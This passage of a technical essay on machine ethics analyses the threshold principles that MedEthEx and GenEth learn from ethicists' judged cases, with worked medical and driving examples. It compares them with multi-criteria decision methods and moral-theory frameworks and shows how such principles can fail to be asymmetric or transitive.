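The number vi,j is the threshold for duty i in clause j. Since the formula always has this shape, a program can store the principle as a list of thresholds. MedEthEx's principle has four clauses:

```
p(a1, a2) ← (Δharm ≥ −4 ∧ Δbenefit ≥ −4 ∧ Δautonomy ≥  3)
          ∨ (Δharm ≥ −1 ∧ Δbenefit ≥ −3 ∧ Δautonomy ≥ −1)
          ∨ (Δharm ≥  1 ∧ Δbenefit ≥ −4 ∧ Δautonomy ≥ −2)
          ∨ (Δharm ≥ −4 ∧ Δbenefit ≥  3 ∧ Δautonomy ≥ −2)
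```

Scores range from −2 to 2, so the difference between two scores is never below −4. Every pair of actions therefore meets a threshold of −4, which makes that threshold inactive. In the line containing Δautonomy ≥ 3, the autonomy threshold is the only active one. The line makes a1 preferable whenever a1 scores at least 3 higher on autonomy, which in this dilemma happens only when the worker accepts a fully autonomous refusal. The antibiotic case, at (−4, −4, 3), meets the autonomy threshold exactly, as do the other eight cases with a fully autonomous refusal, whatever the harm or benefit.

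The next clause has three active thresholds and covers refusals with little at stake. The harm difference in this dilemma is always 0, ±2 or ±4, so Δharm ≥ −1 means that a1 does no worse on harm. Δbenefit ≥ −3 means that a1 gives up at most a moderate benefit, and Δautonomy ≥ −1 means that a1 is the option of accepting the refusal. The virus case, at (0, −2, 2), meets all three conditions. The facial growth case does not, because accepting that refusal would give (0, −4, 2), and −4 is below the benefit threshold.

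The clause with Δharm ≥ 1 justifies trying again when doing so would prevent any harm, provided that autonomy favours accepting by no more than 2. The chemotherapy case, at (2, 2, −2), meets it. The last clause does the same for a large benefit, and the facial growth case, at (0, 4, −2), meets it. The virus case, at (0, 2, −2), does not, because trying again would bring only a moderate benefit of 2 and the clause requires at least 3.

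In Anderson and colleagues' summary of the principle, the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate non-maleficence at all or violate beneficence severely. They see this as support for Ross's view that non-maleficence binds more strongly than beneficence.

The four training cases give that reading only limited support. Among the refusals that are not fully autonomous, only the chemotherapy case has any harm at stake, and a moderate benefit also favours trying again there. The judgment shows that the two together outweigh partial autonomy, but not that moderate harm would do so alone. The clause also covers moderate harm alone because its threshold for benefit is inactive. How the program found its thresholds, which the next section describes, therefore affects what the principle implies about ethics.

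Inactive thresholds also need updating when a scale grows. On a scale where differences run from −2 to 2, a threshold of −2 excludes nothing. If an ethicist later widens the range to −4 to 4, the same threshold will exclude differences below −2 unless the program lowers it to −4.

### Why more can never count against an action

Every condition in a clause is a minimum, so raising a duty difference can never make a true clause false. If accepting the religious patient's refusal is justified when death is likely, it is also justified when less harm is at stake. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a commonsense inference. If one action is preferable in a judged case, it should remain preferable in any case where it compares at least as well on every duty.

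A weighted sum has this property only if none of its weights is negative. Clauses built from minimum thresholds always have it, so there is no need to check for it. However, these clauses cannot express an upper limit, such as a benefit that justifies an action only up to a certain size. This limitation doesn't matter if every additional point on a duty counts in favour of the action.

The property does not guarantee that the thresholds are high enough. MedEthEx's clause for cases with little at stake is also true of the differences (−1, −3, −1), where a1 does worse than a2 on all three duties. That combination cannot occur in the dilemma about refusing treatment, but someone who reused the principle elsewhere could encounter it.

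### Strict priority and vetoes

One duty has strict priority over another if no gain on the lower duty can make up for any loss on the higher one. Leaving out the inactive thresholds, two clauses express this:

```
p(a1, a2) ← Δd1 ≥ 1
          ∨ (Δd1 ≥ 0 ∧ Δd2 ≥ 1)
```

The higher duty, d1, determines the verdict whenever the two actions differ on it, and d2 does so only when they are equal on d1. Using Δd1 ≥ 0 instead of Δd1 = 0 in the second line does not change the verdicts, because any value above 0 already satisfies the first line. For a longer list of duties in order of priority, each duty has a clause requiring a gain of at least 1 on it and no loss on any duty above it.

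*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) discusses a theory of this kind, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams. An army captain is about to kill ten innocent people, and offers to spare nine of them if a passer-by, Jim, kills the other one. Under a theory that only minimises the number of deaths, Jim should accept. The other theory ranks every option in which the chooser kills below every option in which he doesn't, and uses the number of deaths only to rank options within each group.

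In the threshold version, d1 is the duty not to kill, scored −1 if Jim kills and 0 if he doesn't. The duty to keep deaths low, d2, is scored as minus the number of deaths. Comparing refusal with killing gives differences of (1, −9), so the first clause is true and refusing is preferable. The reverse comparison gives (−1, 9), and neither clause is true. Replacing the ten people with a thousand would not change which clauses are true in either comparison.

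A weighted sum can reproduce strict priority only if the differences stay within known limits. If no difference is larger than 4, weights of 25, 5 and 1 put three duties in strict order, because the two lower duties can contribute at most 4 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 24. If the differences can reach 5, the lower duties can contribute 30 and outweigh a one-point advantage on the highest duty, although the clauses would still give the right order.

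A veto blocks an action but doesn't determine what to do instead. A designer writes one by putting an active threshold for the same duty in every clause. In MedEthEx, the lowest threshold for autonomy is −2. Trying again after a fully autonomous refusal gives a difference of −3, so no amount of harm or benefit can make it preferable. The clause with Δautonomy ≥ 3 makes accepting the refusal preferable. Without that clause, the veto would still hold in the antibiotic case, but neither action would be preferable.

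Such a veto applies to differences, so it cannot express an absolute prohibition. If both actions violate a duty equally badly, the difference is 0 and no threshold below 0 has any effect. In Dietrich and List's version of the theory about killing, an option in which the chooser kills is never permissible, even if all his options involve killing, so he may have no permissible option. Under the two clauses above, he should instead choose the option with the fewest deaths. The clauses may work better for a machine that must always do something, but they express a different moral view.

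### The same rules in decision analysis

People choosing between cars, job candidates or building sites also face options that are better in some respects and worse in others. Multi-criteria decision analysis develops methods for such choices. It starts from dominance, where one option does at least as well as another on every criterion and better on at least one. Dominance leaves most interesting pairs undecided, so the field has produced several other methods for comparing them.

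One family of methods, Electre, builds an outranking relation, which holds when one option is at least as good as another. *Electre Methods*, an overview of the family, describes two tests for this relation. The concordance test is a weighted vote among the criteria on whether the first option is at least as good. The non-discordance test lets a single criterion veto this if the first option does far worse on it. The votes are like weights, and the veto is like a threshold that appears in every clause.

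In its basic form, this combination cannot reproduce MedEthEx's verdicts, because it has no condition on how large an advantage must be. An option gets the same vote from a criterion whether it is slightly better or far better on it. In both the virus case and the facial growth case, benefit favours trying again, autonomy opposes it by 2, and harm is equal. Trying again therefore gets the same votes and faces the same possible veto in both cases, so it outranks accepting in both or in neither. The ethicist prefers it only in the facial growth case.

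Dominance-based rough sets, another approach, have that ingredient. Greco, Matarazzo and Slowinski, in *Rough approximation of a preference relation by dominance relations*, start from a table of paired options. For each pair, the table records how the options compare on each criterion and which the decision maker prefers overall, much as MedEthEx's judged cases do. A program then derives "if … then" rules from the table. Szeląg, Greco and Słowiński, in *Variable Consistency Dominance-Based Rough Set Approach to Preference Learning in Multicriteria Ranking*, use rules of this form for numerical criteria:

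```
if Δ1(a, b) ≥ δ1 ∧ … ∧ Δp(a, b) ≥ δp, then a is at least as good as b
```

Except for its conclusion, this is a clause of an Andersonian principle with the inactive thresholds left out. The method also has an explicit counterpart to the commonsense inference about judged cases. If a compares with b at least as favourably on every criterion as c compares with d, then the overall preference for a over b should be at least as strong as that for c over d. Judgments that violate this condition are inconsistent, and rough set theory provides ways to measure the inconsistency.

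Szeląg and colleagues also have rules for concluding that one option is *not* at least as good as another. A decision maker can therefore express a preference for either option, indifference between them, or a judgment that they are incomparable. MedEthEx has only one predicate. When it is false in both directions, a reader can't tell whether the two actions are equally good or the principle doesn't cover them.

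Szeląg and colleagues' treatment of ordinal scales would also be useful in machine ethics. Where a criterion gives only an order, they set a separate limit for each option instead of subtracting. In their example, car a is at least as good as car b if a's top speed is at least 25 km/h higher and a's comfort is at least "good" while b's is at most "medium". Speeds can be subtracted because distances on that scale are meaningful.

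MedEthEx's principle can take the same form. Because its scores come in pairs, Δautonomy ≥ 3 holds in this dilemma exactly when a1 scores at least +2 on autonomy and a2 at most −1. Δbenefit ≥ 3 holds exactly when a1 scores at least +2 on benefit and a2 at most −2. The other thresholds translate similarly. The translated principle gives the same verdicts in all 18 cases. It uses only the order of the labels, so stretching the scale could not change those verdicts.

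Szeląg and colleagues report that rules of this kind are the most general of all known preference models, and that each of the usual alternatives has an equivalent set of rules. For duty differences on a limited scale, this is because rules can express any principle that stays true when a difference increases. Each combination of differences that satisfies the principle gets its own clause, with those differences as the thresholds. The clause covers only that combination and better ones, which also satisfy the principle, so together the clauses cover exactly the cases the principle does.

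Threshold clauses are more general than a weighted sum, but they can take up much more space. With three duties of equal weight and differences from −4 to 4, the rule "prefer a1 if the differences add up to more than 0" takes one line as a sum. As a set of threshold clauses it takes 60, one for each combination that adds up to exactly 1. A reader could check four clauses against their intuitions, but hardly 60. Threshold clauses are easier to read than a sum only when a few sharp distinctions settle most cases, as in the medical dilemma, and the sum is clearer when many small considerations accumulate. Some of the extra generality is also unwelcome, because clauses can produce cycles of preference that a sum of scores cannot.

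A school example from Greco et al. (2001) shows again that comparisons between rules and formulas depend heavily on which formula is used. A director rates students overall as bad, medium or good, based on their grades in mathematics, physics and literature, which use the same scale. Under one of the rules, a student who is good at mathematics and at least medium at physics is at least medium overall. Greco et al. show that the Sugeno integral, a standard formula that combines ordinal grades by taking maximums and minimums, cannot reproduce the director's verdicts because this rule mixes two grades, good and medium.

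But a simple points total can match the rules for all 27 possible combinations of grades. It gives 4 points for "medium" and 5 for "good" in mathematics and physics, and 2 points for either grade in literature. Students with at least 9 points are medium overall, and those with at least 11 are good. As with MedEthEx, the example rules out one formula for combining the scores, but not a sum with unequal steps between grades.

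### Which properties matter, and how

Decision analysts usually take the criteria as given, whereas Dietrich and List make them part of the moral theory. They represent a theory by a "reasons structure", which specifies the properties of the options that matter in a given context and a weighing relation that determines which sets of properties outweigh which others. An option is permissible if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every available alternative. Dietrich and List show that reasons structures can represent a very large class of moral theories.

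In MedEthEx, the three duties are the properties that matter, and the four clauses are the weighing relation. Its theory is pluralistic, whereas JEREMY's is monistic because each option has only one relevant property, its total pleasure. Dietrich and List allow the weighing relation to be incomplete, so that some sets of properties can't be compared, and even intransitive, so that A can outweigh B and B outweigh C without A outweighing C. The weighing relation in a threshold principle can be both incomplete and intransitive.

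Separating the two parts helps with a puzzle that Dietrich and List take from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest may take any piece of cake except the largest. Offered a big, a medium and a small piece, she may take the medium one, but not if the big piece is gone, because the medium piece is then the largest. No fixed ranking of the pieces accounts for both cases. Dietrich and List solve this by treating politeness as a relational property, which depends on both the option and the context.

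MedEthEx also uses a relational property, since an action's beneficence score depends on what the other action would have done for the patient. The principle itself does not change with the alternative.

Dietrich and List also distinguish atomistic theories from holistic ones. In an atomistic theory, adding the same property to both sides of a comparison never changes the result. Theories that add up fixed weights are a special case. A threshold principle is also atomistic, even when no linear weights fit it, because a duty that both actions satisfy to the same degree contributes a difference of 0.

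The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that reasons are holistic, meaning that a fact that counts against an act in one case can count for it in another. In his example, an act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but if the law interferes in private life where it shouldn't, the illegality can be a reason to do it as a protest. Threshold clauses cannot represent this with a single duty to obey the law, since a higher score on that duty never counts against an action. A designer would have to replace this duty with narrower ones, such as obeying legitimate laws and protesting against intrusive laws.

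Dietrich and List confirm that describing the properties differently can turn a holistic theory into an atomistic one, but they warn that unrestricted redescription explains nothing. In the extreme case, the only relevant property of an option is "being this option in this context", and the theory becomes a list of its own verdicts. GenEth can have a milder version of this problem when an ethicist keeps adding features to reconcile conflicting judgments. Each new feature should be one that people would recognise as morally relevant apart from the case that prompted it.

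Even when the properties are sensible, the verdicts don't determine the theory. Dietrich and List show that different reasons structures can yield the same permissible options, just as different scientific theories can fit the same observations. In the medical dilemma, for example, the four clauses and the repaired sum, with its weights of 4, 2 and 3, agree in all 18 cases but give different reasons for accepting the refusal of the antibiotic. Under the sum, the patient's autonomy outweighs the harm and the lost benefit by 27 to 24, whereas under the clause that covers this case, they are irrelevant once the decision is fully autonomous.

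Some philosophers think little is at stake between theories that agree on every verdict. Dietrich and List disagree, because they think a theory should also explain why an act is right. Here, the sum and the clause agree only within the 18 cases. Suppose an ethicist adds a level of harm beyond "severe", with a difference of 6, and a patient makes a fully autonomous refusal with that much harm and a large benefit at stake. The sum then favours trying again by 32 to 27, while the clause still favours accepting.

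## Learning a principle from judged cases

A program found the thresholds in MedEthEx's four clauses using inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that are complete and consistent with respect to the judged cases. Anderson and colleagues chose this method partly because they didn't know in advance how duties relate to one another, such as whether they form an order. Anderson and Anderson add that the method suits a field where training examples are scarce.

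GenEth searches for its thresholds as follows:

1. Start with a single clause whose thresholds are all at their lowest possible values. It is true of every pair of actions.
2. Raise the thresholds until the clause is true of no negative case.
3. If some positive case no longer meets the clause, add another clause with its thresholds at their lowest. Raise these until the new clause is true of no negative case but still true of at least one of the remaining positive cases.
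4. Repeat step 3 until every positive case meets some clause.

The program thus assumes that any action is preferable to any other until a negative case shows otherwise.

### Two driving cases

In the first driving case, an object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The ethicist thinks the automated system should leave the driver in charge. Leaving the driver in charge scores (1, −1, 1) on preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting autonomy, and taking control scores (1, −1, −1). Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives the positive case, (0, 0, 2), and the reverse subtraction gives the negative case, (0, 0, −2).

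Scores run from −1 to 1, so differences run from −2 to 2 and the search starts from ((−2, −2, −2)). Both cases meet these thresholds. The collision and lane thresholds can't separate them, because both differences are 0 in each case. Raising the autonomy threshold by one step does separate them. The result is ((−2, −2, −1)), which is equivalent to Δautonomy ≥ −1.

In the second case, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist thinks the system should take control. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1) and leaving the driver in charge scores (1, −1, 1), so the positive case is (0, 2, −2). The principle from the first case gets this one backwards, since it always sides with the driver's autonomy. GenEth starts again from the lowest thresholds and this time needs two clauses, ((−2, −1, −1), (−2, 1, −2)). Without the inactive thresholds, they are:

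```
p(a1, a2) ← (Δlane ≥ −1 ∧ Δautonomy ≥ −1)
          ∨ Δlane ≥ 1
```

A reader can check all four pairs by hand:

| Pair | Differences | Δlane ≥ −1 ∧ Δautonomy ≥ −1 | Δlane ≥ 1 | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | (0, 0, 2) | true | false | true |
| Case 1 reversed | (0, 0, −2) | false | false | false |
| Case 2 | (0, 2, −2) | false | true | true |
| Case 2 reversed | (0, −2, 2) | false | false | false |

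### Six cases and five clauses

The third case is the driver speeding to a hospital. The two clauses already give the right answer, so GenEth adds the duties about speed and imminent harm but does not change the active thresholds. In the remaining three cases, the ethicist wants the system to take control. Case 4 is the bale of hay with another vehicle close behind. In case 5, the driver is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason. In case 6, a person is in front of the car and the driver has not begun to brake.

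From all six cases, GenEth produced this principle, in which Δharm refers to the duty to prevent imminent harm to people:

```
p(a1, a2) ← Δlane ≥ 1
          ∨ Δcollision ≥ 1
          ∨ Δharm ≥ 1
          ∨ (Δspeed ≥ 1 ∧ Δharm ≥ −1)
          ∨ (Δlane ≥ −1 ∧ Δautonomy ≥ −1 ∧ Δspeed ≥ −1 ∧ Δharm ≥ −1)
```

| Case | Better action | Δcollision | Δlane | Δautonomy | Δspeed | Δharm | Clause it meets |
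|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Changing lanes | Leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Long clause |
| 2. Drifting | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | Lane |
| 3. Hospital | Leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | Harm |
| 4. Bale of hay | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | Collision, harm |
| 5. Speeding | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 | Speed |
| 6. Person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Harm |

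The principle is also false for all six reversed pairs. Anderson and Anderson print the clauses in this order, but in their text they swap the numbers of the last two, matching case 1 to clause 4 and case 5 to clause 5. In the printed list, case 1 satisfies only the fifth clause and case 5 satisfies only the fourth.

The intermediate principles were much less reliable. After the first four cases, the principle was:

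```
p(a1, a2) ← Δlane ≥ 1
          ∨ (Δlane ≥ −1 ∧ Δautonomy ≥ −1 ∧ Δharm ≥ −3)
          ∨ Δcollision ≥ 1
```

It was complete and consistent with respect to those cases. But in case 6 it would have left the driver in charge while the car headed for a person, because the harm difference of −2 is above the threshold of −3. It was wrong about case 5 too, and the earlier versions were wrong about cases 2 and 4. Case 3 was the only one decided correctly in advance. These failures show that completeness and consistency guarantee little when the cases are few. They don't give an error rate, because a good trainer picks cases that will change the principle, and GenEth's help function suggests what kind of case to try next.

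The final principle has similar gaps. Its speed clause comes from a case with a difference of 4, in which the driver was *greatly* exceeding the limit, but the clause's threshold is 1. If the ethicist scores mild speeding at −1, the difference is 2 and the system also takes control. An ethicist who disagreed would have to enter that case, and the program would then raise the threshold to 3.

### When identical cases get opposite verdicts

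Training GenEth on medication reminders produced two contradictions between cases with identical scores. The ethicist resolved one by widening a scale and the other by adding a feature.

In this dilemma, a patient refuses to take a medication on time, and the system must decide whether to notify an overseer. The ethicist wants the system to notify if skipping the dose would cause harm, but not if the medication would only make the patient a little more comfortable. When only comfort is at stake, notifying scores (0, 1, −1) on harm, benefit and autonomy, and not notifying scores (0, −1, 1). Subtracting the scores for notifying from those for not notifying gives the positive case, (0, −2, 2).

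In the next case, the medication would relieve debilitating symptoms, and the ethicist wants the system to notify. On a scale from −1 to 1, the scores are the same as before, so the new positive case is (0, 2, −2), the previous case with the signs reversed. The ethicist resolves the contradiction by widening the benefit scale to −2 to 2. The new case becomes (0, 4, −2), and GenEth can separate the two cases with the clause Δbenefit ≥ 3.

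In another case, the benefit is again small, but the patient doesn't respond to the reminder. The ethicist wants the system to notify, which contradicts the verdict about the patient who refused. A wider scale wouldn't resolve the contradiction, because the benefit is the same in both cases. But this patient isn't interacting with the system, so the ethicist adds interaction as a feature, and GenEth infers a duty to maximise it. The case becomes (0, 2, −2, 2), and the principle gains the clause Δinteraction ≥ 1.

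Before that last case, the principle had three clauses:

```
p(a1, a2) ← Δharm ≥ 1
          ∨ Δbenefit ≥ 3
          ∨ (Δharm ≥ −1 ∧ Δbenefit ≥ −3 ∧ Δautonomy ≥ −1)
```

GenEth found the same active thresholds for harm and benefit that MedEthEx found for refusals that are not fully autonomous, but it did not start from MedEthEx's duties and scales.

Two cases can contradict each other even when their scores differ. Suppose the ethicist wants the system to notify at (0, 4, −2) but not at (2, 4, −2), where notifying would also prevent some harm. No set of minimum thresholds fits both verdicts, because any clause that is true of the first case is also true of the second. A complete and consistent principle of this form exists exactly when no negative case scores at least as high on every duty as some positive case. When that condition holds, a program can always find such a principle by turning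 each positive case into its own clause. The vocabulary has to grow whenever the condition fails.

### How far the learner generalises

Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on four of the 18 possible cases, and the resulting principle was right about the other 14, which they see as support for their approach. However, most of those 14 answers already follow from the four training cases by dominance. A verdict on one case also holds for any case that compares at least as favourably on every duty, so the antibiotic case settles the other eight cases of fully autonomous refusal.

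The table shows the nine cases in which the refusal is not fully autonomous:

| Harm at stake | No benefit at stake | Moderate benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept (dominance) | Accept (training case) | Try again (training case) |
| Moderate | Try again (guess) | Try again (training case) | Try again (dominance) |
| Severe | Try again (guess) | Try again (dominance) | Try again (dominance) |

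Twelve of the 14 answers follow from the training cases by dominance. Only (2, 0, −2) and (4, 0, −2), where harm is at stake but no benefit, tested the learner's guess. These two tests weren't independent of each other, because if moderate harm alone justifies trying again, severe harm does too.

The guess came from the program's search method. The chemotherapy case produced the clause (1, −4, −2), but any benefit threshold from −4 to 2 would have fit the training cases. With a threshold of 0 or below, the clause gives the right answer in both untested cases. At 1 or 2, it is true of neither, and the principle gives no answer. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of clauses would fit and that their program is biased toward restricting as few duties as possible. That bias happened to match the ethicists' view here. The correct answers for all 18 cases also came from one source,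 a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock together with the judgment of the project's own ethicist.

The presumption that an action is preferable until a negative case excludes it did little damage among 18 cases, but it does a great deal in the driving principle. With the scales that the six driving cases require, the five duty differences can combine in 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 ways. By dominance, the six positive cases show that the first action is preferable in 1,645 of these, but the learned principle is true of 15,610, or 86%. A relation that never ranked each of two actions above the other could be true of at most half the combinations, so the principle must often do this. The damage is large even though many of the combinations will never occur on a road.

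Anderson and Anderson report that a decision tree trained on the driving cases covers fewer untested cases than GenEth's principle and is harder to read. They count both as disadvantages. Being harder to read is a disadvantage, but covering more untested cases is an advantage only if the additional verdicts are right.

The order of the search also affects the resulting principle. Case 4 favours taking control on both collisions and harm, so either duty could explain the verdict. GenEth's principle for the first four cases used collisions. Case 6 later required a clause about harm that is also true of case 4, so the collision clause could be deleted and the principle would still be complete and consistent for all six cases.

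Deleting the collision clause would change other verdicts. Suppose taking control would slightly reduce the damage from a collision and nobody is at risk, so the differences are (1, 0, −2, 0, 0). The four remaining clauses favour only leaving the driver in charge, whereas the full principle also favours taking control. No ethicist has judged a case that would decide between the two versions.

### Learning rules with exceptions

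Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, use inductive logic programming to learn which actions are unethical, without comparing pairs of actions. They apply it to a customer service chatbot. Their rules are written in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a rule can contain conditions like "not A". Such a condition holds if the program can safely assume that A is false, so a rule can have exceptions and a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion.

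The trainer enters customers' questions and the chatbot's answers, and labels each answer as unethical or not. In the first example, the chatbot calls a product a healthy way to lose weight without supporting evidence, which is unethical. The program begins with a rule as general as GenEth's starting point:

```
unethical(V) ← answer(V)
```

This condemns every answer. The second example is an acceptable answer backed by evidence, so the program adds a condition, and only answers without evidence are unethical. The third answer warns customers that they will become fat without the product. It plays on their emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer labels it unethical. The fourth plays on emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer accepts it. There are now two rules:

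```
unethical(X) ← answer(X) ∧ not_SupportEvidence(X)
unethical(X) ← answer(X) ∧ spreadFalseBelief(X)
```

At this stage, the rules allow the chatbot to frighten customers with true statements, although Dyoub and colleagues say they also want to teach it not to manipulate people through fear or sadness. As in the driving example, the rules reflect the cases the trainer supplied and leave out what the trainer meant but didn't illustrate.

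The same paper wrongly describes MedEthEx as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum of duties. MedEthEx's developers rejected linear weights and used thresholds.

Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, give a care robot called Hal a human teacher, Robin. A resident, Carla, asks Hal to fetch her some insulin that belongs to Dave. Hal doesn't know what to do and asks Robin, who points out that Dave may be diabetic and need it himself. From six labelled situations, the program learns a rule that amounts to this:

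```
unethical(take insulin from V) ← person(V) ∧ not notdiabetic(V)
```

Because of its double negative, the rule forbids Hal from taking a person's insulin unless Hal knows that the person is not diabetic, so ignorance counts against acting. A threshold principle cannot express this directly, because it requires a score for every duty and represents an unknown harm as just another number.

But the rule leaves out Carla's situation, so it classifies taking the insulin as unethical whenever Dave might be diabetic, even if she would die without it and he had plenty to spare. The program could not have learned otherwise, because its settings only let it add conditions about whether a person is known not to be diabetic. An ethicist working with GenEth could have added Carla's need as a feature. The insulin experiment shows that the program can build a rule from the right fact once a person has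 selected it, which is easier than finding out which facts matter. Dyoub and colleagues say the shortage of training examples is one of their main challenges, and they plan to collect many more scenarios.

### Ethicists' intuitions as training data

All these systems depend on a person's verdicts, and Hooker and Kim object to this. They argue that an intuition may have a place in ethical reasoning but is not itself an argument, and they cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details of a situation changed people's intuitions. They also don't think that consulting professionals solves the problem. The Andersons had written of "an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters", but Hooker and Kim reply that professional intuitions don't differ significantly from those of ordinary people.

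Their evidence for that last claim is indirect. They note in a footnote that the review they cite examined whether ethicists behave consistently with their beliefs and did not study their intuitions about cases. An ethicist may judge a case correctly and still fail to act on that judgment.

Hooker and Kim also see a tension in the purpose of machine ethics. One reason to build self-driving cars is that human error causes accidents. If human moral intuitions are also unreliable, they argue, machines should not learn from them. Hooker and Kim would instead derive rules from formal requirements that an agent's reasons must meet.

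The Andersons agree that people are poor moral models in many ways. In their part of *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), they say that evolution has inclined humans to favour themselves and their own group. They think ethicists can set this bias aside more easily when considering how machines should treat people. They compare this perspective to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society.

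This may reduce self-interest, but it doesn't remove other errors. A statistical model can average out a few bad labels among thousands, but GenEth must fit every judgment exactly. A single case can create a clause, as case 5 did for speeding, and if the judgment in that case is wrong, the clause is wrong too. People can trace the clause back to the case and correct it, provided that someone notices the problem.

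Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They expect less disagreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another. When ethicists do disagree, they say, GenEth can show whether the dispute is over which features are relevant, how strongly each is present or how much weight it has. In Poulsen and colleagues, they apply the restriction to whole domains, arguing that a machine should not operate autonomously in a domain if there is no consensus about the situations it might face there. They also say that many people reject machine ethics from thinking only of life-and-death dilemmas, whereas an eldercare robot mostly faces smaller ones, such as when to remind a patient or recharge its battery.

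Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may have to choose, and that not choosing is also a choice. In the driving dilemma, for example, if the system declines to decide, the driver stays in charge, which is one of the two disputed options. Hooker and Kim also point out that the Andersons hope machine ethics will lead to breakthroughs on dilemmas that ethicists cannot resolve. A program that learns only from agreed cases can at most extend that agreement to new cases.

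Restricting machines to domains with a consensus avoids the forced choice only if the developers foresee the disputed situations. Otherwise, the machine will encounter them after deployment. The Andersons' methods suggest a partial safeguard, in which a machine acts alone only when dominance settles the case and refers the rest to a person. Anderson and colleagues note that an advisory program can pass difficult decisions to its user. For the driving principle, however, dominance settles only 18% of the possible combinations, counting both directions, and a car may have to act within a second. Ben Byford, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, argues that passengers are unlikely to stay alert during a ride, so it may be safer never to hand them control at short notice.

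## Whether a principle puts actions in a usable order

A principle compares two actions at a time, but a robot usually has more than two to choose from, so it has to turn many pairwise verdicts into one choice. In their paper on GenEth, Anderson and Anderson write that a principle can define a transitive relation, which divides the actions into groups ranked by ethical preference. Actions in the same group are equally preferable. In a later paper, they let the machine take any action from the top group. In *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz describe the same step as sorting, in which the robot uses the learned principle to compare its actions and performs the one that comes first.

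Sorting gives a meaningful result only if the verdicts fit together. Four properties matter:

- **Asymmetry:** if a1 is preferable to a2, then a2 is not preferable to a1.
- **Respect for dominance:** no action is preferable to one that dominates it.
- **Transitivity:** if a1 is preferable to a2 and a2 to a3, then a1 is preferable to a3.
- **Acyclicity:** no chain of preferences leads back to the action it started from.

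GenEth's search guarantees none of these properties, because it only fits the principle to the judged pairs. When Anderson and colleagues chose a learning method for MedEthEx, they listed the transitivity of duties as an open question. Anyone can look for failures by subtracting one action's duty scores from another's and checking the differences against the published clauses.

### Two actions, each preferable to the other

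MedEthEx's clause for refusals with little at stake can make an action preferable to one that is better on every duty. The clause applies thresholds of (−1, −3, −1) to the differences between two actions' scores for harm, benefit and autonomy. For example, it makes an action that scores (0, −1, 1) preferable to one that scores (1, 2, 2), because the differences are exactly at the thresholds. It also makes the second action preferable to the first, since the differences are then (1, 3, 1). Differences of (0, 0, 0) meet the thresholds too, so every action is preferable to itself.

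Although MedEthEx's own dilemma never produces such scores, the driving principle learned from six cases fails in a similar way in an ordinary emergency. Suppose a person steps in front of a car that could swerve into the next lane. The two actions differ on only two duties:

| | Lane | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane and hit the person | 1 | −2 |
| Swerve and spare the person | −1 | 2 |
| Stay minus swerve | 2 | −4 |
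| Swerve minus stay | −2 | 4 |

One clause requires only Δlane ≥ 1, which makes staying preferable to swerving, while another requires only Δharm ≥ 1, which makes swerving preferable to staying. A program that acts on the first comparison it tests will therefore behave differently depending on the order in which the programmer listed the actions. It will hit the person if it tests p(stay, swerve) first, but not if it tests p(swerve, stay) first.

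Such conflicts are common in this principle. Apart from the all-zero combination, its 18,225 possible combinations of differences form 9,112 pairs of opposites, such as (0, 2, 0, 0, −4) and (0, −2, 0, 0, 4). The principle is true of both members of 6,497 pairs (71%).

As a repair, Liao and colleagues propose that an action is strictly preferable only if the principle holds in one direction and fails in the other. If it holds in both directions, neither action is preferable, and there is no ethical justification for choosing one over the other.

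The repair restores asymmetry without overturning any judged case. It also keeps every verdict that follows from a judged case by dominance, because the principle is already false of the reversed pair. But the repaired driving principle ranks the actions in only 29% of the pairs of opposites and leaves the rest tied. Hitting the person and swerving are now tied, so a car that may take any action from the top group may still hit the person.

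The repair also leaves the two MedEthEx actions tied, even though one is worse than the other on every duty. A designer can add a tie-break that chooses the dominant action when one of two tied actions dominates the other. Because a higher score never counts against an action in a threshold principle, the tie-break cannot create a cycle where there was none. It doesn't help in the driving example, where neither action dominates.

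### Three actions and no best one

GenEth's principle from its first two driving cases was ((−2, −1, −1), (−2, 1, −2)). Take three actions with these scores on collisions, lane and autonomy:

```
x = (0, −1, −1)
y = (0,  0,  0)
z = (0,  1,  1)
```

The differences x − y and y − z are both (0, −1, −1), which exactly meets the thresholds of the first clause. But x − z is (0, −2, −2), which satisfies neither clause. So x is preferable to y and y to z, but x is not preferable to z, which means the relation is not transitive.

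With the repair, x ties with y and y ties with z, because the principle also holds in the other direction for both pairs. But z is strictly preferable to x. The actions can't be sorted into the groups that Anderson and Anderson describe, because putting tied actions together would put all three in one group, and x and z are not equally preferable.

Ties that don't carry over are a nuisance, but at least z is a reasonable choice here. A strict cycle leaves no such choice. Consider three actions and a principle with three clauses:

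```
a = ( 1,  0, −1)          a − b = ( 1,  1, −2)
b = ( 0, −1,  1)          b − c = ( 1, −2,  1)
c = (−1,  1,  0)          c − a = (−2,  1,  1)

clauses: (1, 1, −2), (1, −2, 1), (−2, 1, 1)
```

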